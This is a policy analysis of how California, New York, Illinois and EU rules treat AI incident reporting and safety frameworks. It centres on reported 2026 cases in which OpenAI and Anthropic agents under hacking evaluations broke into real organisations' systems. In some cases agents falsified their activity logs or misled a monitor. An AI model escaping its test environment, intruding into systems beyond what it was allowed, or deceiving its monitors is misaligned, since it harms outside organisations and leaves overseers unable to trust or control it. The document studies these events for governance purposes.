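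| OpenAI, German website | Reuters on September 4 | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | Independent researchers on September 11 | No formal EU report by September 18 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic on July 30 | Notice to the European Commission before publication |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic in September | None known |
| Meta | Meta, soon after OpenAI's disclosure | None known |
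| Google | Press reports in September, which Google confirmed | None known |

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began this review on July 23, had identified three incidents by July 24 and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

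Anthropic's first search missed the oldest incident, which dated from January. It came to light in August while staff were collecting records for METR, which is investigating all four cases. Reporting deadlines start only once a developer discovers an incident, so they could not have revealed this one sooner, and a company that rarely checks its test records will have little to report.

OpenAI was slower to disclose the German case. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that company officials had known about it for weeks. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed it only after their story appeared.

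It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the German case to the EU. On September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) included his statement in their coverage of the German website. But eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the German case. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

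### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
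4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, and the second requires it on a very large scale. Only the fourth can cover a near miss. None of the three states would require a report if a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt.

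Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights.

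| Event | The three US states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| One person dies | Only if it results from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the weights | Yes |
| Serious damage to property | Only above $1 billion, as a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, nobody hurt | Not by itself | Yes, under the Code |
| Breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | No | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer | Yes, if it meets every condition in the fourth category | Not by itself |

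The EU definition is broader but vaguer. Euractiv points out that the Act leaves unclear how severe an incident must be to require reporting. Since OpenAI reported only the Hugging Face attack, which seems to be the worst of its known incidents, Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

In the German case, the agents used someone else's website without permission, but no one was hurt and the known damage was small. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. OpenAI could have reported it anyway, and the Commission could still argue that taking over a website is a serious cybersecurity breach.

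A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could also argue that a break-in that did little damage is not a serious incident, because the Act's own definition does not mention hacking.

### Whether California should have received a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so whether SB 53 required one depends on its fourth category of incident.

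In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide it. A report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, answered much of that question in late August, two weeks after the California official spoke. It found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a very clear example of misleading a monitor.

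The attack also seems to have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation to measure its agents' hacking ability, not to see whether they would falsify their records. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering events outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound too broad. The exception applies only to deception during a test meant to provoke it.

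The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. California could reply that SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and that hundreds of agents did so together. But the state would still have to explain how that made more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. The office's conclusion is defensible, though it looks weaker after METR's findings than it did on August 10.

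Anthropic's incidents fit the fourth category less well, because the company found no attempt at concealment. It did find weak evidence that Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation did not always match the model's internal state. When Anthropic later ran new monitoring software on the records, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude wrongly that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 therefore misled a monitor, but it may have done so only because its own reasoning had led it to a convenient belief. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so a developer has to decide whether this qualifies.

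A company may need weeks of investigation to answer such questions, which defeats much of the purpose of early reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports should produce that information, and that the law should not require a developer to have it before reporting. They would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even without harm, and would let agencies adjust the list. The federal bill drafted in June 2026 would have covered failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

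### Deadlines and what starts them

| Rule | Deadline | Starts when the developer | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days | Discovers the critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Learns of the incident, or apparently has enough facts to reasonably believe it happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
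| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Apparently the same as New York | State emergency management agency |
| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
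| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | Same | Same |

A company that hasn't signed the Code must report to the EU "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. A signatory can keep its first report fairly short, but must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

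When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. In the Hugging Face case, the Code's deadline would not have started when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24, so a report on a serious breach would have been due on July 29, the day before it disclosed them publicly. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The official gave no dates, and it is not known whether Anthropic filed a formal report.

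California's deadline leaves developers more room to delay than New York's or Illinois's. A developer that knows a model misbehaved, but has not decided whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, can argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois seem to limit this argument by starting the deadline when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

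The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use the model to attack a hospital, the danger would be imminent, but the theft would not meet that definition until someone was hurt, so the rule might not apply.

### An invented example

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco has signed the EU's Code. On Wednesday, March 3, 2027, it tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model. The model gets out of the test environment, enters a Dutch furniture maker's server and copies customer records. Staff notice that evening and stop the test. Nobody is hurt. On Friday, March 5, they discover that the model had altered its activity log to mislead the company's monitoring system.

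| Recipient | Due | Is a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, and possibly a Dutch authority | March 8 | Probably under the Code, if the breach is serious; unclear under the Act |
| New York | March 8 | Unclear |
| Illinois | March 8 | Unclear |
| California | March 20 | Unclear |
| Police or another emergency authority | No deadline | No, because there is no imminent danger to anyone |

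The EU reporting period starts on March 3, when staff learn that their model broke in, and the later discovery about the log doesn't change that. If the company decides that the breach was not serious but that the copying of customer records broke rules protecting fundamental rights, it has 15 days to report, until March 18. If the server had controlled a port and the intrusion had done serious and irreversible damage to the port's operations, the report would have been due on March 5.

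California's deadlines can't start before March 5, because the break-in alone is not a critical safety incident, though the altered log might make it one. The hack itself can be reportable under EU rules, while California's rules can require a report only because the model lied about it.

Whether the states require a report depends mainly on how much risk the deception shows. The company could reasonably decide that catastrophe was no more likely than before if the model had clumsily deleted one line, but that conclusion would be much harder to defend if the model had studied the monitoring system and evaded it for hours. If the company had designed the test to see whether the model would mislead its monitors, the exception for such tests might apply even though the model attacked a real firm.

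If all the staff who worked on this model had been in California, the model might also fall outside New York's law, in which case New York could not require a report.

A cautious company could avoid most of these problems by reporting to every authority on March 8. But it would have to explain to California why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. That would mean stating in writing that its unreleased model had shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers might object.

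None of these rules expressly requires the company to tell the furniture maker about the incident. The furniture maker, a Dutch firm, would probably have to report the loss of customer data itself under EU privacy law, but it might not know that anything had happened, as two of Anthropic's victims did not.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on October 9 in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

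That day Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the office was asking the most advanced developers about security, including whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. In a later speech she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. She did not name the companies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

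On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Reuters also carried the story. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle to applying the Act is its exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in the kind of tests it runs before a release, so it has a good argument that the Act did not apply. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but it may not apply to a model that never reaches the market, and some of the models involved may never be sold.

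The Commission's case against OpenAI may be stronger. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in late June. If the model was already on the EU market at the time of the attack, OpenAI could not easily describe it as a research model. The other model was unreleased, so the Commission might have to work out what each model did.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing once the model entered a real company's system. This argument seems weaker, because the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data outside a laboratory, and neither company meant its test to leave the laboratory.

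Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An incident involving only an unreleased model could fall outside both the state laws and the Act. The state laws cover unreleased models but apply only to incidents that involve harm or deception. The Act covers hacking even when no one is injured, but it may exclude unreleased models.

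OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that the incidents took place before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to a request for information, so both companies had reason to answer carefully in October even if they believed their tests were exempt.

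### What outsiders can learn

No state incident report about any of these events is publicly known, but California may have received reports that it has not made public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has instructions for submitting reports confidentially, and the state's public records law does not apply to these reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

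The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted versions. A California report gives only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. OpenAI would not have to explain how its test environment failed or how long the company took to notice.

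Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office. The owner of the German website could have done so, and Hugging Face could have reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The office would still have had to decide whether the event met the definition.

The EU also keeps incident reports confidential, but its spokespeople have been more open about whether a company has filed one. They confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Journalists can therefore roughly compare a company's public account with what it told the EU.

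Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, the hacked organisations, independent researchers and reporters. Even the METR and Redwood investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. The company limited it to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

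On September 16, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster disclosure, along with further cases of models acting unexpectedly. The framework is voluntary, but California could enforce its commitments if OpenAI included them in its SB 53 safety framework.

Readers may be unable to tell from California's anonymised summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, which company reported a listed incident. If the summary lists no incidents, that could mean that no developer thought its incidents met the definition, or that one of them failed to report something it should have.

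## Whether developers write one safety framework or several

Incident reports are confidential, but California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare the frameworks with the laws. If developers follow the strictest jurisdiction's rules everywhere, their frameworks should contain promises that only one law requires, and should not limit those promises to the places where that law applies.

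Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear to publish separate safety frameworks for California and Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two documents, but one covers what the law requires and the other covers what the company has chosen to do.

| Company | Document that serves the law | Separate company policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, since December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
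| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, since May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google | No separate compliance document | Frontier Safety Framework |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, rewritten in June 2026 | None known |

### Why two companies keep two documents

Anthropic published its compliance framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first such plan from a major AI company. According to Anthropic, the framework covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

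OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The Code entitles the AI Office to the full version, so OpenAI presumably has a longer, unpublished text. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it includes practices that go beyond the law.

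Each company has a practical reason for the split. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like a threat to human existence, whereas SB 53's definition starts at 50 casualties. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the laws' compute thresholds, so the company can apply it to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

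The split also affects what the companies can be fined for and what auditors check. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its SB 53 framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would have to argue instead that the company had misled the public. An Illinois auditor in 2028 would check Anthropic's compliance framework and might never look at the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed that policy's main procedures, but no law requires that review.

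This arrangement is defensible, since a company that risked a fine for missing any of its goals would probably set easier ones. But readers then have to work out which promises are legally binding. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review from the research group GovAI, argues that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document. A single document also has a drawback, since Google's lawyers have reason to be cautious about every sentence in it. The reviewer found the new governance section thin because it doesn't identify who can block a release or explain what happens when internal teams disagree.

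### What OpenAI limits to Europe

OpenAI limits one promise to models subject to the EU AI Act. It will update their Model Reports if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or further training. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Both commitments come from the Code, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

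The limit mostly affects who can read the updated report. If OpenAI reassesses a model because it is on sale in France, it reassesses the same model that people use in Texas. But the report goes to the AI Office, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it. A model that OpenAI sold only in the United States would get no updated report under this clause.

The framework also assigns legal responsibility by market. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This division determines which company a regulator contacts, but it doesn't change how OpenAI tests a model.

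Most of the remaining text in OpenAI's framework applies to all covered models and combines EU and California requirements. It covers the risk of harmful manipulation, which only the Code requires. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, which matches SB 53's deadline. A company that wanted one procedure for several laws would probably write its framework this way.

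A combined framework doesn't always match each law exactly. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk mentions more than 50 deaths, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries. A model that could help someone kill ten people and seriously injure 200 would meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI presents the death threshold as an example of what its definition includes, so the wording probably doesn't break the law.

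Neither OpenAI nor xAI names the New York or Illinois law in its framework. They don't need to yet, because neither law's framework requirement has taken effect.

### How xAI's framework changed

xAI rewrote its framework shortly before each of the two main legal deadlines. In August 2025 its document was called a Risk Management Framework, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). On December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a version under the statute's own term, "frontier AI framework", which quoted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and stated that the document complied with the law. xAI (2026) replaced that version on June 30, about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

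| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it names | SB 53 | The EU's Code |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The Code's four risks |
| Test for release | Numerical limits on two benchmarks | xAI must find the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Attackers it plans for | Motivated non-state actors | Insiders, sophisticated non-state actors and state-sponsored actors |
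| Outside testing | Cites independent tests of hacking ability | Mentions no independent evaluators |

The June version covers more risks and more attackers but would be harder for outsiders to check. In December xAI promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. MASK is public, so an independent researcher could run it on xAI's Grok models and check whether they met that limit. The June version refers to "risk tiers" without defining them.

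Fear of liability under SB 53 may explain the vaguer wording, but other explanations are possible. A limit of one lie in two was very lenient, and xAI may have considered its tests out of date. It may also have given the AI Office numbers that it left out of the public text.

xAI no longer mentions SB 53, but it still has to comply with it. The company probably saw the Code as the more demanding text and expected a framework based on it to satisfy California too. That would fit the theory that the strictest rule becomes the working rule, at least for the choice of subjects.

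### The spread of manipulation as a listed risk

Since only the Code requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, this risk is a useful marker of European influence.

In late 2025 few companies listed this risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found it in Google's framework but not among the categories in OpenAI's. Those categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, plus a few areas for further research. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework that December, it listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

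By July 2026 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all added manipulation to the documents they use for legal compliance. Anthropic (2026) now says its compliance framework covers manipulation, but the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect that month has no threshold for it. Anthropic had therefore not changed its own view of whether manipulation is among the most important risks, and the Code is the most likely reason it added manipulation to the compliance framework.

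However, the additions are thin. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, although the Code calls for measurable tiers for each of the four risks. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it for manipulation beforehand. This is reasonable, since an influence campaign depends on many accounts and messages that a laboratory test can't easily reproduce, but it isn't what the Code requires. xAI names manipulation as one of its four main risks but doesn't explain how it addresses it, as it does for the other three.

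Google's changes to its security rules may matter more. Its framework had recommended protecting model weights to Security Level 2 on a scale from the think tank RAND. In April 2026 Google added protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers for models that could be dangerous if misused. Those are roughly the attackers covered by the Code's minimum security goal. The GovAI review doesn't attribute the change to the Code, but it lists specific measures, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response staff. Preventing theft of the weights protects people everywhere, because a thief could use the model in any country.

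### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

A company can also weaken its policy after a law takes effect. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It replaced that policy on February 24, 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

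Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Critics can answer that every developer could make the same argument, and then none would pause.

In December, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It withdrew this one openly, publishing both the new text and its reasons. But SB 53 did not prevent the withdrawal, and because the policy was a separate voluntary document, the change may not have counted as a change to Anthropic's legal framework.

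The Code still bars Anthropic from releasing a model with unacceptable risks, whatever competitors do. Although Anthropic sets its own criteria for unacceptable risk, the rule could now affect a release decision. In 2025 it seemed redundant because Anthropic's policy already contained something similar.

### External evaluation before release

If companies had turned the Code's call for independent testing before release into a worldwide promise, their public frameworks would be the obvious place to make it. OpenAI, Google and xAI don't promise outside testing for every release:

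- OpenAI "may solicit" help from external experts, including independent evaluators.
- Google may involve outside parties "as needed", according to the GovAI review, which found no explanation of when that would be or what they would see.
- xAI mentions expert testers in its June framework, but doesn't commit to using independent ones.

Anthropic names Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR among the organisations that have tested its models, but it lists outside evaluation among techniques it "may employ". Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an external review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company,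 can also request a review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. The reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and don't have to test the model themselves.

A company that uses one framework for both Europe and California has a reason to avoid stronger wording. Suppose OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework that independent experts would test every new model. If it later skipped the tests for a small model that qualified for an exception under the Code, European regulators would have no grounds to object, but California could seek a fine because OpenAI had broken its own framework.

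Vague wording doesn't show that a company skips outside tests, because the Code applies to signatories whether or not they repeat its requirements in public, and they must describe their evaluations to the AI Office in the Model Report. Developers also give government testers early access under voluntary agreements, some of which predate the Code, so a company that uses an outside tester isn't necessarily doing so because of the Code.

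System cards offer a better test of whether the Code is changing behaviour, because SB 53 now requires large developers to report the role of third-party evaluators for each new frontier model. If the Code is having an effect, outsiders should have tested every release that doesn't qualify for an exception, including minor ones, and should usually have had about 20 business days to do it. If outside testing is mainly voluntary, it will probably be concentrated on flagship models and vary with how much time the company has. Models launched in the United States months before Europe would be especially informative, since the Code would not yet require outside testing at the American launch.

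### What reviews of the frameworks found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. METR looked for nine elements and quoted the relevant passages alongside text from the Code and SB 53.

| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
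| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to evaluate | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Companies agree most on the general elements of a safety framework and less on those that could delay a product or make a test harder to pass. Only Google and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion as a risk.

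The counts cover companies' written commitments and don't measure whether companies kept them. They also don't separate strong commitments from weak ones, so a stated intention to explore outside oversight can count as much as a firm promise. METR finished the review in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the review is most useful as a baseline for measuring later changes.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, also shows that one document can address both laws. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November, METR added material from SB 53, including a section on reporting risks from internal use, and marked which passages came from each source. METR doesn't claim that the template fully complies with either or that it makes a model safe. But the template suggests that a company with a framework written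 for Europe can adapt it for California with little extra work.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions of their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also reports that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. The index therefore supports the idea that the deadlines prompted companies to write more, but not that they made firmer commitments.

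### Did the laws copy the companies?

A framework can match a law because the company followed the law or because legislators copied the company. Much of the evidence suggests that legislators did the copying. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. METR first reviewed such policies in August 2024, almost a year before the Code and more than a year before SB 53. The policies already included capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for stopping.

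GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. CSIS notes that Anthropic also wrote a transparency proposal for legislators while states were debating their bills. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company described the law as formalising what responsible labs already did. A capability threshold in a 2026 framework is therefore almost no evidence that the developer added it because of a law.

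Changes that companies had little other reason to make are better evidence of the laws' influence. The clearest example so far is manipulation, because three companies added it within about seven months, all three had signed the Code, and Anthropic left it out of its voluntary policy. The timing of xAI's two rewrites also suggests that the laws influenced them. Google's stronger security is harder to interpret, since it could be a response to the Code, to more capable models or to competitors. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's announcement about complying with SB 53, so companies may also be learning from each other's legal documents.

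Meta would be a useful comparison because it didn't sign the Code. In METR's review, Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. If later versions added manipulation and a similar security goal at about the same time as the signatories' frameworks did, an industry-wide trend would be a more likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the AI Act's duties also apply to Meta, so small developers below the legal thresholds would make a better control group.

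If a developer drops a promise from its voluntary policy but keeps it in its separate compliance document, it would probably have abandoned the promise entirely without the law. Anthropic's February rewrite is a good case to check.

None of this would show whether companies test their models better. To find out, someone would have to compare similar releases from before and after August 2025, checking how many outside evaluators took part, how long they had, what access they got and whether their findings delayed a launch. The AI Office can make part of that comparison from the Model Reports it receives, but those reports are confidential.

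## Evidence of regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means changing where or how a company operates so that it falls under a weaker rule. Proving it requires showing that the company changed its location, market, product or legal route, that a rule caused the change, and that the company faces a weaker duty as a result. Causation must be shown because companies also delay European launches for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as a shortage of chips or missing translations.

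A kind of arbitrage is shown if the public record contains all of this evidence. It is plausible if a rule gives developers a real incentive and their conduct is consistent with it, but it is uncertain whether the incentive caused the conduct or whether the resulting duty is weaker. It is unsupported if the conduct has a better explanation or a developer would gain very little from the move.

### Refusing to sign the EU's Code

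Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to Reuters' *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI therefore accepted the safety commitments and turned down the rest, so its choice is no evidence of arbitrage against safety rules.

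Neither xAI nor Meta has changed its position. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, and names xAI separately. Meta and all the large Chinese developers are missing. Meta could still join, because the Commission set no deadline for signing.

Meta plausibly engaged in regulatory arbitrage by refusing to sign the EU code of practice. Its change of legal route and its reason for the change are both on record, but it is less clear that its duties became weaker. Meta still owes all four duties under Article 55, though it avoids some of the Code's specific commitments, such as using outside evaluators and reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. However, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported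 that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Refusing therefore benefits Meta only if the Commission accepts less from it than the Code requires of signatories, and no public evidence shows whether the Commission has done so.

The refusal matters more now than in 2025. On October 12, 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta published no benchmark results to support this claim.

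Constantin also writes that Meta's obligations in Europe depend on whether it publishes Muse Wonder's weights, which Meta had not decided. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it almost certainly belongs in that category, and publishing the weights would not reduce Meta's obligations under the safety rules.

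### Withholding products from Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on late releases. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or never arrived, and 7% did so in the UK, according to Euronews (2026). Regulation was the primary cause in 56 of the 68 cases. (A model that was late in both places seems to count twice, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26.)

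Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, reports that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, accounted for most of the regulatory delays to frontier AI releases, and that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any in the period they studied.

The British figure supports that conclusion. Britain has no AI Act, but it kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Privacy law can therefore explain delays in both places, while the AI Act can directly explain only the roughly 15 additional delayed releases in the EU over eight years. Even those have other possible causes, including EU competition law.

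Individual cases point the same way:

- **Competition law.** In June 2024 Apple delayed three AI features in the EU, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, according to the German broadcaster DW. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Apple's AI features reached the EU in 2025 with an update to the iPhone's software.
- **Privacy law.** The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links Meta's delays to the GDPR. Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived in the EU 18 months after their American launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also discusses Google's postponement of its Bard chatbot as a privacy case.
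- **The AI Act.** Taylor Wessing names it as the regulation cited for a delay by OpenAI in 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so OpenAI can hardly have been avoiding those. The Act also has separate rules for AI products.

Copyright appears in xAI's reasons for not signing the whole Code, but not as the stated cause of any of these delays.

Meta's Llama 4 looks more like an attempt to avoid the AI Act. TechRepublic reported in April 2025 that Meta had released these models everywhere except Europe. Llama 4's acceptable use policy withholds the licence from people domiciled in the EU and companies based mainly there, although Europeans may use products that others have built with the models. Such a clause could in principle shift legal duties to other companies, because under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product and sells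 it in the EU can become the responsible provider if the model's developer has clearly excluded that market.

However, the Act's safety duties do not explain the exclusion well. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, but neither of the Llama 4 models that Meta released. Those two probably fell below the threshold for systemic risk. Even if they had been above it, releasing them in the EU that April would have given Meta until August 2027 to comply, because the Act gives older models extra time.

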